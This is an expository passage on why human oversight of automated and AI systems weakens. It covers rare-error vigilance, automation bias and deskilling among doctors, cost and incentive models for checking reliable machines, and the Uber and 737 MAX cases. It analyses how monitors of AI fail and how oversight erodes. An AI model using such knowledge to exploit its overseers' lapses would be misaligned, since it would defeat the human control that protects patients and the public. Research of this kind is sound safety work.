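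Overseers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if they stay alert. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and part of it follows from probability. Suppose a pump's display shows an odd reading for 80% of the wrong rates it proposes and for 5% of the correct ones. If one rate in ten is wrong, 1,000 proposals produce odd readings for 80 of the 100 wrong rates and 45 of the 900 correct ones. An odd reading therefore means an error in 80 cases out of 125, or 64%.

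If only one of the 1,000 proposed rates is wrong, about 50 correct rates will still produce odd readings. Fewer than 2% of odd readings now indicate an error, and a nurse who investigates every one will follow about 62 false leads for each real error found. The display is as informative as before, but the nurse learns that odd readings are usually harmless and begins to dismiss them. People also tend to stop looking sooner when they almost never find what they are searching for.

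Bainbridge considered solving this by making errors more common, but rejected the idea because operators would stop trusting a computer that failed more often.

Experiments seldom show how large the effect is in practice, because researchers need enough errors to count. In the heart-sound trial, the AI was wrong on 20 of the 40 sounds, and half of the sounds were abnormal. In breast screening, by contrast, radiologists find cancer in about five or six of every 1,000 women, according to trial figures collected in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses. A nurse who checks 50 rates per shift, on a pump that gets one rate in 1,000 wrong, would encounter an error about once every 20 shifts. People probably catch a smaller share of the errors from a machine this reliable than laboratory studies suggest.

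### Deferring to a machine that is usually right

On average, it makes sense to follow a machine that is more accurate than you are. If an AI is right 90% of the time and its overseer 80%, the overseer will make fewer mistakes by accepting every output than by ignoring the AI. But an overseer who accepts every output catches none of the AI's errors. Bainbridge saw a contradiction in the job itself, because companies install a computer when human judgement is not good enough for the task, and then ask a human to judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable.

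Overseers may also have personal reasons to agree with the AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University, says that an expert who overrules the AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision, so agreeing can seem less risky.

Researchers found automation bias among doctors more than twenty years ago. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong computer advice about mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases. They therefore caught 52% to 67% of the errors, close to the result for heart sounds. Tsai and colleagues reported in 2003 that correct computer advice helped physicians read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), but wrong advice made them far less accurate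 than they were without help.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined whether experience protects radiologists from being misled by an AI's errors. Twenty-seven radiologists assessed 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, radiologists at every level of experience made significantly fewer correct assessments, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. Training in the use of AI may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians with such training were still misled by a model's wrong advice.

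A later eye-tracking study suggests how some of these errors happen. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI failed to flag a cancer, the median reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71% to 39%. The readers' eyes also settled on these cases less often and for less time. They may have missed cancers because they never looked at them closely, rather than because they saw and dismissed them. Cancers that an AI misses may also be fainter than others, which could partly explain both results.

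Doctors sometimes make the opposite mistake and fail to use good advice. In a randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, physicians with access to GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model scored 92% by itself. Sánchez notes that he found no other randomised trial of this kind, and that this one used written case descriptions instead of patients. Models have improved a great deal since then, but that does not help doctors who disregard the model's answers.

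Automation bias is therefore only part of the problem. Telling the physicians in the heart-sound trial to trust the AI less would have helped them in the last block but hurt them in the first.

### Does skill fade?

Bainbridge expected operators to lose skill as well as attention. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots, corrects, and overshoots again. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has only watched for years may have become a beginner. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people seldom use it. Operators seem to know that they lose skill without practice. Bainbridge mentions a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

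The best-known evidence that this happens with AI is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspected polyps on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date. When working without AI, the same 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before it was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

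A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effects of other changes made at the same time, and the centres also became much busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggests that doctors may have found less because they were busier and more tired. The researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out, so they could not check whether the doctors were rushing.

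The patients also differed between the two periods. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), who reviewed the study for the American College of Gastroenterology in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some differences probably remained. The centre with the highest initial detection rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points. That could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Although the doctors found adenomas in fewer patients, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed.

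When the doctors used AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also lower than the 28.4% they had found without AI before. Perhaps the AI made up for only half of the skill the doctors had lost, or perhaps the heavier workload reduced detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in colonoscopy, because the doctors working without it had already become worse through exposure to it. Zhou finds this hypothesis hard to support without knowing which doctors in each trial had used AI before.

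A newer trial in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

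| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the improvement among inexperienced doctors while they used AI. Between the first and last phases, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

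This trial does not rule out a loss of skill. The uncertainty range for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Inexperienced doctors also improve with practice, and their improvement over the many months of the trial could have hidden some harm from the AI.

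The two results may both be right, because the doctors were working under different conditions. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. In that case, the doctors had changed their habits without losing any skill. Osmani suspects this too, since three months is a short time to lose skill built over 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues cite two laboratory studies that fit this explanation. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI, and in the other, readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

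It matters a great deal to a hospital whether doctors working without AI have lost skill or merely look less carefully, since a habit should be easier to correct than a lost skill. The difference doesn't matter to the patient being examined. Neither study tests Bainbridge's larger worry, that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned by doing the work by hand, and that the next generation will never acquire those skills. Even the least experienced Norwegian doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began.

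### When people do better

AI helps doctors most reliably in narrow detection tasks, where it marks a spot and the doctor can check it immediately. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. Sánchez reaches a similar conclusion for breast screening. But a three-month trial at Zhou's hospital found no significant difference, and the hospital stopped using the system.

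In these tasks, the doctor only has to take a second look at a false mark, and a polyp that the AI overlooks is still visible on the screen. The doctor also has to keep moving the camera and searching, so the job never becomes pure monitoring. But the colonoscopy trials only compare doctors with AI to doctors without it. They show that doctors do better with the AI, but without a comparison to the AI working alone, they can't show whether the doctor improves its results.

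A person and a machine can do better together than either does alone if, as with the drug pump, the person catches more errors than they cause. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100 and its overseer, working alone, in 80. If the overseer catches 58% of the AI's ten errors and spoils three of its correct outputs, together they get 92.8 cases right. The benefit disappears if the overseer spoils 5.8 correct outputs, or about one in 16. If the physicians in the heart-sound trial had the same catch rate in the first block as in the last, they spoiled about one correct recommendation in six and would have gained more from leaving good advice alone than from catching a few more errors.

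People also do better when a failure is obvious in a single case. A doctor can tell that a model is wrong when it calls a plainly ill patient healthy, but a gradual decline in the model's performance across thousands of patients is much harder to see. Sánchez discusses a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when researchers tested it independently. The model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and the doctors who used it had not noticed the problem in routine work. Schlicker and colleagues think that hospitals and developers, who can monitor results across many patients, may be better placed to find such failures than a doctor who sees one patient at a time.

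Checking must also take less effort than doing the work again. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because the operators still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

The evidence that AI helps is stronger than the evidence that it harms human judgement. Sánchez, who reviewed nine main studies and selected them alone, concludes that randomised trials have shown that AI improves detection. He treats the findings on misleading advice and skill loss as signals, because they come from single studies or weaker designs and do not establish how large or lasting the effects are. The heart-sound trial randomised the timing of the recommendation, but every physician experienced the same decline in reliability.

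Experiments could overstate how often hospital staff catch errors, because frequent errors keep volunteers alert and volunteers know that someone is measuring them. They could also understate it, because volunteers put no patient at risk when they accept a wrong answer, may have had only minutes to get to know the AI, and cannot order another test or ask a colleague. A nurse who has worked with the same pump for a year, by contrast, may know exactly when it goes wrong.

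People also need practice to catch a machine's errors well, and good automation deprives them of it. Operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience in controlling the process and thinking about it, while those whose machine almost never needs help get none. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

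## Why does human checking get more expensive as AI gets better?

A check costs the same whether or not it finds an error, so each caught error costs more as errors become rarer. Suppose a nurse spends $5 worth of time checking each rate that a drug pump proposes, and catches 80% of the wrong ones. If the pump is wrong once in 100 decisions, the hospital spends $625 on checking for every error caught. If the pump is wrong once in 10,000 decisions, that rises to $62,500. Whether that is too much depends on how much harm the error would have done.

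### What a check is worth

Let *p* be the machine's error rate, *q* the overseer's catch rate, *H* the harm from an uncaught error and *c* the cost of a check. The check is worth making if

p × q × H > c

The left-hand side is the harm that one check prevents on average. With q = 0.8, H = $10,000 and c = $5, a check is worth $80 when the pump is wrong once in 100 decisions, and $0.80 when it is wrong once in 10,000. The break-even point is one error in 1,600 decisions. If the pump is more reliable than that, the hospital would do better to spend the nurse's time on something else.

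Severe harm can justify checking a very reliable machine. Suppose the machine makes one error in a million decisions, and each uncaught error does $10 million of harm, as an error that kills someone might. A check that catches 80% of errors then prevents an average of $8 of harm per decision, which is more than the $5 it costs.

That leaves a margin of only $3, and overseers sometimes reject correct outputs. If each wrong rejection also did $10 million of harm, rejecting just one correct output in about 3.3 million would erase the margin, and nobody is that reliable. If a wrong rejection only caused a delay that cost $1,000, it would take three in every 1,000 to erase the margin. It therefore makes sense to have people check very reliable machines mainly where stopping is cheap and safe, for example where a treatment can wait an hour. The catch rate also tends to fall when errors are rare,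 so the value of a check probably falls faster than *p* does. If q fell to 0.4, the check would be worth $4 instead of $8, which is less than it costs.

### When somebody else bears the harm

A firm that expects to pay for only part of the harm will do a different sum. If it bears a share *s*, it will check only if

p × q × s × H > c

In the $10 million example, a firm that bears half of the harm values the check at $4 and drops it, although the check is worth $8 to everyone together. If H = $10,000 and the firm bears a tenth of the harm, it checks when the error rate is one in 100, because each check saves it $8. It stops checking when the rate falls below one in 160, although patients would benefit from checks until the rate fell below one in 1,600. An improvement in the machine can therefore create a conflict between the firm and its patients.

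Liability law can raise *s*, but it also has to divide the bill between whoever uses the AI and whoever made it. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model this choice. In a medical version of their model, an AI predicts whether a patient has a disease, and a doctor can make an effort to find out whether a risky treatment would do this patient any good. The doctor keeps making more effort until a little more would cost as much as it saves, which happens when

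marginal cost of effort = doctor's share of liability × perceived error rate × chance that the treatment is useless × harm

This is close to the firm's inequality, except that the doctor acts on what they believe the error rate to be. A doctor who thinks the AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases, when it is really wrong once in 100, sees only a tenth of the benefit of checking carefully. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also treats workers' mistaken beliefs about AI as part of the reason better AI may not improve joint results.

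If doctors judge the AI's accuracy correctly, the best rule in Obidzinski and Oytana's model is to make them fully liable. The AI's maker still has a reason to invest in accuracy, because doctors will pay more for an AI that exposes them to fewer claims. If doctors overrate the AI, they make too little effort even when they are fully liable. Moving some of the liability to the maker can then help, but it also gives doctors less reason to be careful, so the overall effect could be good or bad. The model assumes that both sides can pay damages. A small clinic or a start-up may not be able to, and then a court can't make it pay for all the harm.

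### Paying people to look

A hospital that wants its nurses to check every rate may not get careful checks, because it cannot see how hard they are thinking. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called the resulting problem the human-AI contracting paradox. The more reliable the AI, the more a firm has to pay people to stay vigilant. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational manager may respond by delaying the AI, running it unchecked, or choosing a less reliable one, even when a vigilant person working with the better AI would give the best results.

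Suppose a careful check costs the worker an effort worth *e*, and the firm pays a reward for each catch. A check leads to a catch with probability p × q, so a worker who cares only about money will make the effort only if

reward ≥ e / (p × q)

With e = $1, p = 0.0001 and q = 0.8, the reward has to be at least $12,500.

A $12,500 reward for catching an error would cost the firm only $1 per check on average, because the firm would pay it once in 12,500 checks. But a worker who makes 50 checks per shift would wait about 250 shifts for a bonus, or roughly a year. The bonus would also tempt workers to report errors that aren't there, so the firm would need a reliable way to confirm each catch.

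The cost is much larger when the firm pays for correct results instead of caught errors. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) analyses a general model of this kind and treats Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. In the model, a worker who makes no effort submits whatever the AI produced. More effort raises the chance of correcting an error, with diminishing returns, and each extra unit of effort burdens the worker more than the last. The firm sees only whether the final output is correct, and it can't pay a negative amount.

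With the numbers above, a lazy worker submits a correct output 99.99% of the time and a careful one 99.998% of the time. The difference is still p × q, or 0.00008, so the firm must still offer $12,500. But it pays that amount for nearly every decision, because nearly every output is correct whether or not anyone checked it. Yin and colleagues prove that when the firm pays a fixed sum per correct output, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Paying only for a random sample of outputs does not help. For more elaborate rules, such as a bonus for overall accuracy, they give a lower bound that grows with the logarithm of 1/p, which only doubles when the error rate falls from one in 100 to one in 10,000.

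However, the cost depends heavily on how many decisions the firm judges together. Suppose it pays a bonus only if a batch of 10,000 decisions contains no errors. A worker who never checks will earn the bonus 37% of the time, and one who always checks will earn it 82% of the time. A bonus of about $22,200 is then enough to justify $10,000 worth of effort by the worker, and it costs the firm an average of about $1.80 per decision. The firm would have to use larger batches as the machine improved, and at 50 decisions per shift, a batch of 10,000 already takes 200 shifts.

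The fear of losing a job can work in a similar way. If a job is worth $50,000 more to a nurse than the next best one, and the hospital dismisses anyone who misses an error, the nurse has enough reason to check until the error rate falls below one in 40,000. The paradox is therefore most serious for people who earn a small fee per item, such as data labelers, but it also affects salaried staff once errors are rare enough.

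Yin and colleagues propose a payment scheme that does not depend on the AI's error rate. The firm plants some outputs it knows to be wrong and pays a bonus for correcting them. If 1% of outputs are planted errors, a bonus of $125 is enough, and the average cost is again $1 per decision. Their full method, which also chooses which items people should label, reduced the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% in tests on survey data and 70% on protein data. Those tests used simulated workers with an assumed effort curve, so the results don't show how real people would respond to the bonus.

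In some models, an organisation does better with a worse AI. For example, in Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), an organisation that needs a person's effort may invest less in the reliability of its AI. Some evidence suggests that a worse AI can keep people alert. In an experiment that Harvard describes, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with a lower-quality AI were less likely to automatically select the candidate it recommended.

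Using a less accurate machine to keep people alert is much less attractive where errors can kill. Suppose a hospital has a machine that is wrong once in 10,000 decisions and that nobody checks, and replaces it with one that is wrong once in 1,000 so that its nurses stay alert. The nurses would have to catch 90% of the errors to keep patients as safe as before, and doctors in experiments caught far fewer.

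### Oversight as a safe harbour

Managers often add a person to an automated system because doing so seems cautious. In *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, Zanardelli (2025) calls this assumption a "safe harbor" and argues that it can be wrong, because the firm pays for both the person and the machine and may not get better work.

Zanardelli simulates a firm that gives a task to a person, a machine, or both. Each attempt gets a performance score between 0 and 1. The firm earns that score multiplied by a profit margin, and pays a penalty if performance is too poor. He assumes margins of 0.4 to 0.6 for people, 0.7 to 0.9 for machines, and 0.1 to 0.5 for both together, since the firm then pays both sets of costs. The table shows a hard task, with margins from the middle of these ranges. The performance scores are illustrative, and the penalty equals the shortfall from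 a perfect score whenever that shortfall is 0.2 or more.

| Who does the task | Performance | Margin | Penalty | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Machine | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.10 |
| Both, and they improve on each other | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Both, but no better than the person | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.09 |

Combining the person and the machine is the best choice if they improve on each other, but worse than using the person alone if they don't. But on an easy task where the machine scores 0.9, the machine earns 0.72 on its own, while the combination could earn at most 0.30 even if it were perfect.

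Much of this result follows from the assumed margins. A firm that used people only for doubtful cases would not pay both costs on every task. Zanardelli also caps the penalty at one unit, the maximum value of a perfect performance before costs. This may be reasonable for an office, but the harm from an overdose can be thousands of times greater than the value of one correct dose. When errors can do that much harm, even a small improvement could justify paying the overseer. The simulation supports the narrower point that a manager should check whether the person improves the results before relying on that improvement.

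### Which cases to give to people

If people can tell where a machine is likely to fail, they do not have to check everything. Suppose a pump is wrong once in 10,000 decisions overall, but all of its errors occur in a recognisable 1% of cases, such as patients with kidney disease. Within that group it is wrong once in 100 decisions. Checking one of those decisions is worth $80, and a hospital that checks only that group spends an average of five cents per decision across all patients. Bastani and Cachon recommend AI of this kind, which is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Cachon says in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that knowing when to let the AI take a task is a separate skill from reviewing or correcting its work.

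Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a way to divide the cases using data. Their method applies to yes-or-no questions on which an AI gives a probability *x* that the answer is yes. The AI has to be calibrated, which means that of all the cases it rates at 70%, the answer is yes in 70%. If the AI decides alone, it will be right with probability *x* or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The researchers then measure V(x), the probability that a person who sees the AI's estimate gives the correct answer. The person should decide if

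V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

and the AI should decide otherwise. The difference between the two sides is the share of cases in which the person corrects the AI, minus the share in which the person spoils a correct answer. Multiplying it by *H* gives a value to compare with the cost of the person's time.

Economists call V(x) a sufficient statistic because a designer who knows it does not need to know why people respond as they do. The curve already reflects any laziness, stubbornness or overconfidence. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability that the AI's message implies, and not on its wording or on which other cases the AI handles alone.

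Agarwal and colleagues tested it on fact-checking. In 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements as true or false, aided by an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that each statement was true. When the AI was completely unsure, people were right 62% of the time, clearly better than chance. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people would have been more accurate if they had accepted its answer. The researchers used these results to design several arrangements, which they tested on new participants. The times in the table are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw.

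| Arrangement | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | none |
| People decide everything, without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

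Dividing the cases between people and the AI was more accurate than giving them all to either one, and it took less than half as much human time as having people decide every case. Showing people the AI's estimate in the uncertain cases made almost no difference. The method predicted the accuracy of each arrangement to within 1.6 percentage points.

The researchers then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with access to the internet. By itself it would be right 86.4% of the time. If people made every decision with its help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division of the statements between people and the AI would give people 13.9% of them, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. People would have to judge about 35 statements for each additional correct answer, up from about 20 with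 GPT-4o.

These figures combine Sol's answers with the responses of people who saw GPT-4o's estimates two years earlier, and people may treat a better AI differently. The researchers also examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 involved a wrong or ambiguous label in the answer key.

The method would be harder for a hospital to apply than for a fact-checking service. The hospital would need to know V(x) for cases in which the AI is almost certain, since those are the cases it would like to automate. If the AI is wrong in one such case out of 10,000, the hospital would have to observe about 10,000 to see a single error, and many more to learn how often its doctors catch errors. The AI may also stop being calibrated when the patients change, and it could then be confidently wrong in the cases that nobody checks.

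### What the models leave out

The contracting models assume that workers care only about pay and effort. Nurses and pilots also have a professional duty, a licence to lose and a wish not to hurt anyone. Even the fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did more than the money justified. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, so checking a statement the AI was sure about could earn them almost nothing extra, yet they still spent about 60% as long on these statements as on the most uncertain ones. They were members of the public, so professional duty can't explain this. They may have overestimated how much they could add, since 16% of the statements they called definitely true were false.

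Common-cause failures make a check worth less than the inequality suggests. If they account for one error in five, a catch rate of 0.8 on the other errors becomes 0.64 overall, and the check's value falls from $8 to $6.40. Shared information can also distort people's judgement. Moehring and other researchers studied several hundred professional radiologists and gave some of them an AI. The AI was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists, yet those who had it did no better on average than those who did not. They gave the AI's opinion too little weight and treated it as independent evidence, when it was often based on the same features of the same scan. Wharton reports that Moehring suggested a slightly weaker AI trained on different information could sometimes help radiologists more.

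Checking also has a hidden cost if people need practice to stay good at it. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model in which people learn from handling the AI's failures and lose skill on cases that they leave to the AI. To keep their skill constant, they must work on at least this share of cases themselves:

γ / (φ × π + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from failures and γ is how fast they forget. If φ is ten times γ, people have to work on half of the cases when the AI fails one time in ten, and on 91% when it fails one time in 100. If people learn as much from cases the AI gets right as from its failures, the required share does not depend on the AI's reliability. A radiologist who reads a scan unaided surely learns something from it whether or not the AI would have got it right, so the required share is probably lower than the basic model implies.

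The most important omission for safety is uncertainty about *p*. Suppose a firm is 99% sure that its machine makes one error in a million decisions, but there is a 1% chance that a hidden fault makes it wrong once in 1,000. The average error rate is then about 11 in a million. In the $10 million example, this makes a check worth $88 instead of $8, and nearly all of that value comes from the possibility of a hidden fault.

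This does not justify checking every decision forever, because checks become less valuable as they keep finding no errors. If the hidden fault existed, an overseer who catches 80% of errors would expect to catch about four in 5,000 checks. If the overseer catches none, the chance of a fault falls from 1% to about 0.02%, and the next check is worth about $9.50. The firm therefore has most reason to check when a machine is new and whenever the software or the patients change.

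Direct evidence from real workplaces is thin. The studies of recruiters and radiologists involved professionals and support the claim that a better AI does not automatically produce better joint decisions. But they don't test whether the pay needed to keep a nurse or a plant operator vigilant rises as errors become rarer. Yin and colleagues and Zanardelli relied on simulations, and Obidzinski and Oytana's model is purely theoretical. Staffing records alone would not settle the question. A hospital that stops checking after it buys a better pump may have found that the checks no longer prevent enough harm, or it may be ignoring harm that its patients bear. To tell which, an outsider would need to know the pump's error rate, how often nurses catch its errors, and how much of the harm the hospital would pay for.

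## How have cost and speed worn human oversight down?

Organisations usually lose human oversight through a series of small savings rather than by deciding to give it up. Each saving looks harmless because nothing goes wrong immediately. Official investigations of a self-driving Uber test car and the Boeing 737 MAX recorded some of these savings in detail, and robotaxi companies now face similar choices with thousands of cars on the road.

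### How organisations drift

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pictured an organisation moving within three boundaries: bankruptcy, a workload that staff will not accept, and accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier ways to do the job to avoid overload. Both tend to move the organisation towards accidents unless something counteracts them.

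Managers can see losses in the accounts, and overworked staff complain, but nobody can see exactly at what point accidents begin. Rasmussen thought that several layers of protection make that point harder to see, because people who weaken one layer notice no effect as long as the others hold. Suppose a drug pump makes one error in 10,000 decisions, a ward's pumps make 1,000 decisions a month, and its nurses catch 80% of the errors. An error then reaches a patient about once every 50 months. If the hospital cuts staff and the catch rate falls to 40%, an error reaches a patient about once every 17 months. The risk has tripled, but the ward still has almost an even chance of going the next year without an uncaught error. The hospital's managers could easily conclude that the cut was safe and make another.

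In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced a related process at NASA, which led engineers and managers to approve the 1986 space shuttle launch that killed seven astronauts. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The designers had not meant this to happen, but the shuttles came back safely, and each time the engineers found reasons to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. By her account, the people involved were mostly following NASA's procedures, so stricter enforcement would not have stopped them.

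Both ideas fit almost any accident in hindsight. Investigators look closely at companies that had a crash after cutting costs, but seldom at companies that made the same cuts without a crash. Rasmussen's model also has no units, so a manager cannot use it to calculate how close the next accident is. It is more useful for deciding where to look for trouble.

A hospital can wear down human oversight of its pumps in several ways. It can employ fewer nurses to watch them, give each nurse more pumps, allow less time for each check, or shorten the nurses' training. It can also move the nurses from the bedside to a control room in another city, where they see the display but not the patient. Even after all these changes, the hospital could truthfully say that a person oversees every pump.

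Time pressure may be the hardest of these to see from outside. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) argues that productivity targets and scarce time push people from real scrutiny towards "routinized acceptance". Spatola, a social psychologist, cites his own experiments, in which people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers and then missed even obvious errors. His article is an opinion piece about government offices, but a nurse with a quota of checks has the same reason to hurry. The hospital can count the checks the nurse finishes, but it rarely learns how many errors the nurse missed.

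### One operator instead of two

Uber cut the number of people watching its self-driving cars about five months before one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives an unusually full account of what the company changed and why.

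Uber used to put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, ready to take over. The other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and made notes on unusual events. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. It told investigators that a new tablet had made the note-taking simple enough for one person, and that the change let it add more test vehicles.

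On the night of the crash, the operator's phone streamed a television show for the whole trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight.

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to then hold off hard braking for one second, to keep the car from braking violently for false alarms, and the operator got no alert when that second began.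 According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding and prevent the crash, but the operator looked up about one second before impact.

Other safeguards were missing or little used. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, and in a British test that recreated the crash with a dummy, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Uber had also installed a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones, fired nine and retrained nine. Uber knew that some operators used phones at the wheel, but it still had each operator watch the road alone.

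A second person might have prevented the crash. The note-taker's job was to look at a laptop, so that person might not have seen the pedestrian either, but few people would stream a television show with a colleague sitting next to them. The NTSB called the second operator a safeguard, both as a second observer and as a reminder of the first operator's duties.

The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors they listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to guard against complacency. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, so an operator on that road had little reason to expect trouble.

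When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it went back to two people per car. It also installed a camera system that alerted both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away from the road for several seconds, and it limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. These changes required no new science. Uber could have kept its second operators in 2017, but it would have needed more people to run the same number of cars.

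### Pilots as the backup on the 737 MAX

Boeing relied on 737 MAX pilots to correct a software malfunction but left them badly prepared to do it. The case is relevant to AI oversight even though the plane's automation used rules written by engineers rather than machine learning.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their size and position made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushes the nose down. The plane had two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. MCAS used only one, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down when it didn't need to.

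Boeing expected pilots to deal with such a malfunction, and federal guidelines assume that they will respond within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites an internal Boeing simulator test in which a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the problem. The pilot found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not share this result with the regulator or airlines, and the law did not require it to. Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. An alert that should have warned them when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the planes, and Boeing kept delivering the planes after it learned of the fault.

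In October 2018, a newly installed sensor on a Lion Air plane in Indonesia gave false readings, and MCAS began to push the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the part of the tail MCAS was moving. They landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next day, a different crew flew the same plane. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people.

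Three crews faced the fault in flight, and the only one that recovered had a third pilot in the cockpit. That pilot had no controls to operate and could concentrate on diagnosing the fault, the step that had taken Boeing's test pilot so long. Three flights are too few to prove anything about crew size, but they should concern supporters of single-pilot flight.

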